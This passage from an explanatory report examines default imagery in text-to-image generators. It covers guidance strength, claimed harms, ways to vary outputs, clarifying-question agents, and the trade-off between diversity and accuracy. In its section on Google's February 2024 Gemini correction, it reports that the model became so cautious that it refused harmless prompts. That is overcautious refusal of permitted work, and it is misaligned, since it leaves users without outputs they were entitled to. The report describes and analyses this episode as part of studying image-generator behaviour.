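The 98% share of nineteenth-century halls among ChatGPT's art museums is not a reliable estimate of their share in the training pictures, because guidance alone can change the share. The table uses the formula in reverse, with only two types of building, to show which share before guidance would produce 98% afterwards.

| Strength of guidance | If halls and modern rooms are equally common overall | If halls are half as common overall |
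|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 79% | 70% |
| 7.5 | 63% | 48% |

The original share could be anywhere from just under half to nearly all. Real generators follow the formula only roughly, so the true range may be wider. Preference tuning could also have raised the share further. If ChatGPT added "grand nineteenth-century hall" to every prompt, the pictures would be almost no evidence of how often the word "museum" is paired with such halls in the training data.

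Even a correct estimate would apply only to training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. The share among those pictures can be very different from the share among all pictures of the subject, as the example of the mechanics shows. It also differs from the share among real museums, because photographers and stock agencies have already selected what to show.

If a model draws a nineteenth-century hall by default, it must have learned the features of such a hall somewhere, and it must connect them with the prompt. A setting that never appears may still have been fairly common in the training data, since guidance at strength 3 reduces a 15% share to 2%. The absence of converted factories from fifty pictures is therefore poor evidence that the training data contained none. Asking for a converted factory by name would be a better test.

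To learn more about the training data from a model's pictures, researchers need to remove the later stages. They could take an early Stable Diffusion model, which has no chatbot in front of it, set the guidance to 1, and use real training captions about museums as prompts. They could then compare the generated buildings with those in the original pictures. Seshadri and colleagues have shown that, for pictures of people, matching the prompts to the captions makes the generated pictures much more similar to the training pictures. Raising the guidance step by step and then shortening the prompts to "a museum" would show how much each change adds to the share of grand halls.

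## What harm has been shown and what changes a default

Writers on generated images say that default settings make institutions look dated, reduce countries to one look, distort the record of architecture and degrade the training data of later models. Researchers have documented the images much better than their effects. Several methods make the images more varied, though some reduce accuracy or image quality. When Google tried to correct narrow defaults in 2024, its generator produced historically inaccurate images.

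### Four claims of harm

| Claimed harm | What researchers measured | What those studies did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Museums and libraries look dated | Age, size or style of the rooms in generated pictures | Whether viewers come to think of the institutions as dated |
| A country shrinks to one look | Variety of houses and backgrounds; residents' ratings | Whether viewers' ideas of the country change |
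| The record of architecture becomes distorted | Accuracy of generated styles and building parts | Whether wrong pictures displace right ones in searches or lessons |
| Later models get worse | Loss of variety in experiments with repeated training | Whether generated buildings have affected a released model |

For architecture, Magrill and colleagues warn of a "silent distortion of the shared visual commons". Students learn what "Gothic" or "Doric" means largely from pictures, search engines may list generated pictures beside photographs, and many generated pictures carry no visible label. The researchers also expect teachers to return to printed textbooks, which would shut out people who can't afford them. They measured how often the generators made mistakes, but they did not count generated pictures in search results or test any students, so the distortion is a prediction.

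Another possible harm is model collapse, in which a model trained on generated pictures loses quality. Rare settings are especially likely to disappear. Suppose 2% of a generator's museum pictures show a converted factory. A random set of 100 has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing no factory, and a model trained only on that set could not learn that a museum might occupy a factory. Experiments with repeated training on generated data have produced this kind of loss, but keeping real data in the training set prevents much of it. Commercial training sets contain both real and generated pictures, in proportions that companies rarely publish.

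The evidence on how generated pictures affect viewers' beliefs mostly concerns pictures of people. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) counted gender stereotypes in pictures from three generators and wrote that such pictures "could" affect how viewers think of women and minorities. They cite an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues in which looking up occupations through pictures strengthened people's gender bias more than looking them up through text. Pictures of places may well have a similar effect, particularly when viewers have no first-hand experience of what is shown. Museum visitors can compare a generated hall with real ones, but most people outside Egypt have never seen an ordinary Egyptian house.

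An experiment on buildings would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show one group twenty AI-generated images of museums and another group twenty photographs of randomly chosen museums, then ask both groups what share of museums occupy old buildings and whether they would like to visit one. Asking again a week later would show whether any difference lasted.

### Describing the building in the prompt

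The simplest way to change a default is to name what the picture should show. This works for a glass table but often fails for a Doric capital, so success depends on whether the model has learned to connect the words with the shape.

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports that some stereotypes persisted in DALL-E even when the prompt explicitly contradicted them. OpenAI's corrections had worked fairly well for occupations, producing images with a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features, but many other stereotypes remained. The paper suggests that OpenAI focused on occupations because researchers had studied them most. If so, architectural defaults, such as those for museum ceilings, will be corrected only after someone tests them.

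A chatbot can also undo some of the user's work by rewriting their prompt. *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*, an article in The Decoder, describes an experiment with 1,891 participants in which automatic rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by nearly 58%. The result applies to one rewriting method and an old generator. A rewrite that respected the user's aims could still help.

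Users must also notice that there is something to specify. A plausible image of an old hall gives them no sign of this, unlike the visibly wrong images that people rated poorly in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*.

### Asking the generator to leave something out

Older generators have a poor record of removing things on request. For a study titled *Non-responsiveness of DALL-E to exclusion prompts suggests underlying bias towards Bitcoin*, Spennemann (2025) gave ChatGPT a complex prompt for DALL-E and then told it to remove the Bitcoin imagery from the result. He repeated the request four times in each conversation, which produced five pictures, and deleted the conversation before starting another. He summarised the outcome in later work on how faithfully DALL-E 3 follows prompts, writing that the model could include unwanted elements that explicit instructions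 did not remove.

That summary gives no failure rate. The design also makes the symbols harder to remove than in a fresh request, because the earlier prompts and the word "Bitcoin" stay in the conversation. If ChatGPT then writes "no Bitcoin symbols" into the new prompt, the image model receives the word it associates with the symbols. Comparing the repeated requests with a new conversation that never mentions Bitcoin would show whether the symbols persist because the default is strong or because the system handles "no" badly.

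The problem extends beyond Bitcoin. *Negation blindness in large language models* reports that GPT-4, Gemini and Copilot all failed to produce the right pictures for requests containing "no", and that tests in English, Hindi and French supported the finding. One likely cause is that captions describe what a picture contains. Few people caption a photograph of a museum "a gallery without a skylight", so a model has little chance to learn what that phrase means.

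Describing the replacement should therefore work better than naming the unwanted object. For example, "a low white ceiling with rows of electric spotlights" describes a ceiling unlikely to have a skylight, without using the word "skylight". A negative prompt also avoids the word "no", but the model may switch to another default, as in the test on past decades, where SDXL replaced many black-and-white photographs with paintings.

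### Making the pictures differ from one another

Many generators return several pictures at once, but this helps little when a default is very strong. If 98% of art museums come out as nineteenth-century halls, the chance of at least one other building among *n* independent pictures is

P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

A user who generates four pictures has about an 8% chance of seeing anything other than the default, and would need 35 for a slightly better than even chance. Generating a large batch and keeping the most varied pictures therefore takes a lot of computation. It also can't add a setting that the batch lacks, as *T-DIG* (2026) points out.

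Other methods work during image generation. *CADS* (2023) adds noise to the signal from the prompt, then gradually reduces the noise. The generator therefore follows the prompt loosely at first, when it sets the broad composition, and more closely later. At high guidance, this preserved more variety than the ordinary method, and it worked better than just lowering the guidance.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRepel*, push the pictures in a batch away from one another. The program compares the numbers that represent small parts of each picture. If a part of one closely resembles a part of another, it changes the first to make them less alike, and it leaves dissimilar parts alone. The change might also weaken the match with the prompt, so a second step corrects it. Let *d* be the change and *h* the direction, with length 1, that leads towards the prompt. If *d* points partly against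 *h*, so that *d* · *h* is negative, the program uses

corrected change = *d* − (*d* · *h*) *h*

This removes only the part of the change that works against the prompt. The repulsion lasts for the first few steps, for example three of 25 in FLUX.1-dev.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with eight others on three image models, generating four pictures per prompt. They tested each method at four values of the setting that trades quality for variety. Theirs had the best trade-off on FLUX.2-Klein-9B and the second best on FLUX.1-dev and SDXL. The claim in the paper's title, variety "without compromising quality", holds only at moderate settings.

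Papers on other methods report different costs:

- *TPSO* (2025) reports a rise in its variety score from 1.10 to 4.18 on everyday scenes, with image quality maintained.
- *DiverseVAR* (2025) reports a slightly worse match with the prompt. Rewriting the prompt preserved quality but added much less variety.
- *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that variety often costs quality, but reports gains in variety at competitive quality by adjusting the starting noise.

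The quality scores may be biased, since several come from programs trained on human preferences, and these programs could score a white concrete museum lower because it looks unusual. Some of the measured drop in quality might then reflect the removal of the default, which was the purpose of the method.

Variety scores have the opposite weakness. Four images of skylit halls may score well because they differ in angle and colour, even though the type of building never changes. *T-DIG* addresses this by letting the user say in words what should vary. A user could ask for different buildings but the same curator.

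In *Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026), a program rather than the image model chooses which features to combine in an image. A language model first compares small groups of real examples and lists the features that vary. The program then estimates how often each combination of those features occurs, picks one at random and prompts the image model to produce it.

The researchers' clearest test used weather reports, where the true frequencies were known. With a plain prompt, the language model's reports covered 21% of the real combinations of weather. The new method raised this to 68%, compared with 83% for samples drawn from the original weather data. They also report more varied pictures from leading image generators.

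This seems the most promising method for museums because it separates what a generator can draw from how often it should draw it. But it needs a suitable collection of real examples. If these were tourist photographs, the program would reproduce tourists' preference for grand halls. A random sample of museums, with one photograph of each, would give a very different mix.

### Asking the user

A chatbot can ask the user about details the prompt leaves open instead of varying them. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built three systems that do this, using Google's Gemini 1.5 to ask the questions and Imagen 3 to generate the images.

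All three build a "belief graph", a list of the things the picture might contain, with their features and the relations between them. For a homemade breakfast, the graph might include a 9% probability that the food is American and a 35% probability that there is a fork, even though the prompt didn't mention one. Each item also has an importance score, since the type of food matters more than the type of wood in the table. The user can answer questions or edit the graph, and the system then writes a more detailed prompt.

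The three systems choose their questions differently. One multiplies each item's importance by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and asks about the item with the highest result. Another gives the graph to the language model, which picks the question. The third chooses without the graph, following general principles such as avoiding repetition and asking about what is most uncertain.

To test them, the researchers gave a simulated user a target picture and a detailed description of it. Each system started from a short prompt and could ask questions for 15 turns. The table compares Imagen 3 alone with the third system, which did best on nearly every automatic measure.

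| Test set | Match with the detailed description | Similarity to the target picture | Imagen 3 alone ranked closest in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 0.30 → 0.78 | 0.52 → 0.66 | 18% |
| Photographs and cartoons (ImageInWords) | 0.37 → 0.66 | 0.52 → 0.59 | 22% |
| 30 scenes for artists and designers | 0.35 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 13% |

Asking questions clearly helped, but less than the headline figures suggest. The abstract says the match with the description at least doubled, but on ImageInWords the final score was only 1.8 times as high. A large increase was also likely because the simulated user took its answers from the same description that the scoring program used. Similarity to the target picture rose much less.

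Hahn and colleagues report that people preferred the systems that asked questions in more than 80% of cases. But people ranked four pictures, three of which came from such systems, so one of them would have come first 75% of the time by chance. When people ranked content on ImageInWords, one of the three came first about 78% of the time. The third system came first in 24% of those rankings, only slightly more than the 22% for Imagen 3 without questions. The advantage was much clearer for style and for the designers' scenes.

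Of 143 regular users of image generators, about 60% thought clarifying questions were likely or very likely to help, and another 31.5% said they could. Wrong assumptions frustrated 60% of the users at least occasionally, and 83% said the same about having to revise prompts repeatedly. However, these users were judging a proposed feature, and they might soon find answering fifteen questions more annoying than getting an image with the wrong ceiling.

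The stronger a default is, the less likely the first system is to ask about it. If the system gives a nineteenth-century hall a probability of 98% and all other buildings 2%, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. A question about the building would then rank far below an equally important one about whether the curator holds a clipboard, and the system would fail to ask it. The graph also contains the chatbot's probabilities rather than the image model's, so it could miss a default that comes from the image model. The chatbot could use a list of defaults from earlier audits to choose its questions.

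### Google's correction in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon found that its pictures of historical people could be badly wrong. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) mentions racially diverse soldiers in Nazi Germany's Wehrmacht and female popes. Google's first statement, quoted by 9to5Google, admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark" on history but called the diversity of its pictures "generally a good thing". Google then paused the generation of all pictures of people.

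On 23 February, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the decision in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with generated images. Its users come from all over the world, so someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. But a user who asks for a white veterinarian, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what the prompt describes.

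He says the failure happened because the tuning did not allow for cases that "should clearly not show a range", and because the model became so cautious over time that it refused harmless prompts. He does not explain how the tuning worked or how often the mistakes occurred. Google began to restore pictures of people in August 2024, first for paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements and better tests but does not say whether the historical mistakes had stopped.

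Google had tried to correct a real problem, since a generator that draws every football player with the same skin colour has an exaggerated or false default. Its mistake was to apply the same correction to prompts that had already narrowed the possibilities. The same could happen with buildings. A converted power station is a reasonable response to a request for an art museum, but it would be wrong if the prompt asked for the Louvre in 1850.

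### Variety against accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this conflict with 756 groups of people from historical events. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without an instruction to show diversity. A face classifier then labelled the results. These are the figures for race in DALL-E 3:

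| Instruction | Accuracy on the most common group | Accuracy on which groups are present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 64.9% |
| Show people from diverse groups | 72.3% | 56.6% |
| The same, after looking up facts on Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% |

The instruction to add variety made the pictures less accurate, though they were often wrong without it. When the generator looked up the facts first, the pictures were more accurate than they had been without the instruction. Variety and accuracy therefore conflict much less when a generator checks what the prompt implies before adding variety.

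The paper's most striking figure, a 182% increase in the departure from real levels of diversity, is less reliable than the table. It matches the average of four increases for DALL-E 3, and two increases of more than 300%, both for gender, account for most of it. One of those two is based on a row of results that is identical in all four columns to a row for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error.

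Friedrich and colleagues tested for both too little and too much variety. Their 60 prompts include some that leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", and some that largely fix one of them, such as "pope". Most of the nine models rarely added inappropriate variety but showed too little variety where the prompt was open. Adobe Firefly showed the most variety but also made more inappropriate changes. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the best method was to have a language model decide which features the prompt left open and add suitable details.

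Even researchers can find it difficult to decide which details a prompt leaves open. Their list of prompts with a fixed race includes "olympic medal winner", although Olympic medallists come from all over the world. The decision is harder for buildings because a prompt can fix the century but leave the country, the owner's wealth and the local materials open.

Correcting the gender and race of the people in an image can also change the setting. *FairImagen* (2025) shows that stronger corrections for "a photo of a face of a CEO" also change the background and style, which it treats as a loss of consistency. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), which changes the hidden instructions to the language model inside an image generator, instead counts varied backgrounds as a benefit. Both views are reasonable, since a company making a series of matching portraits wants the same office each time, while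 someone looking for ideas may want different ones.

### Repeated symbols in 2026

Newer image models follow prompts much better, but their images aren't necessarily more varied. *ACVA-Bench*, from October 2026, had six models make three pictures for each of 150 abstract Chinese words. An AI judge checked whether each picture conveyed the word's meaning, and another program compared the visual metaphors in each set of three.

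| Model | Pictures that conveyed the meaning | Variety of metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.4% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 79.6% | 1.01 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 0.92 |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 1.28 |
| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 1.15 |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 0.97 |

The last column is an entropy, which is 0 if all three pictures use the same metaphor and about 1.58 if all three use different ones. GPT-Image-2 was the most accurate model and by far the most repetitive, for example in using wedding rings for "marriage".

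Some of the weaker models' variety probably comes from mistakes, since a model can misinterpret the same word in different ways. Gemini is a fairer comparison with GPT-Image-2 because it conveyed the meaning nearly as often. Its metaphors were about twice as varied, so accuracy does not require as much repetition as GPT-Image-2 showed. The scores for meaning are rough, because the AI judge's ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.36).

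*ACVA-Bench* also found that about 16% of all sets, and 31% of those from NextStep-1.1, looked varied but repeated the same idea. This supports the concern that a set of skylit halls in different colours could score well on variety.

Triaridis and colleagues illustrate the same tendency in ordinary scenes. In their five GPT Image 2 pictures of a cat curled up next to a teddy bear, the model fills in the missing details in similar ways, though five pictures are only an example. The counts of houses in *GeoDiv* cover only older models, so we can't tell from them whether GPT Image 2 repeats its buildings as often as its symbols.
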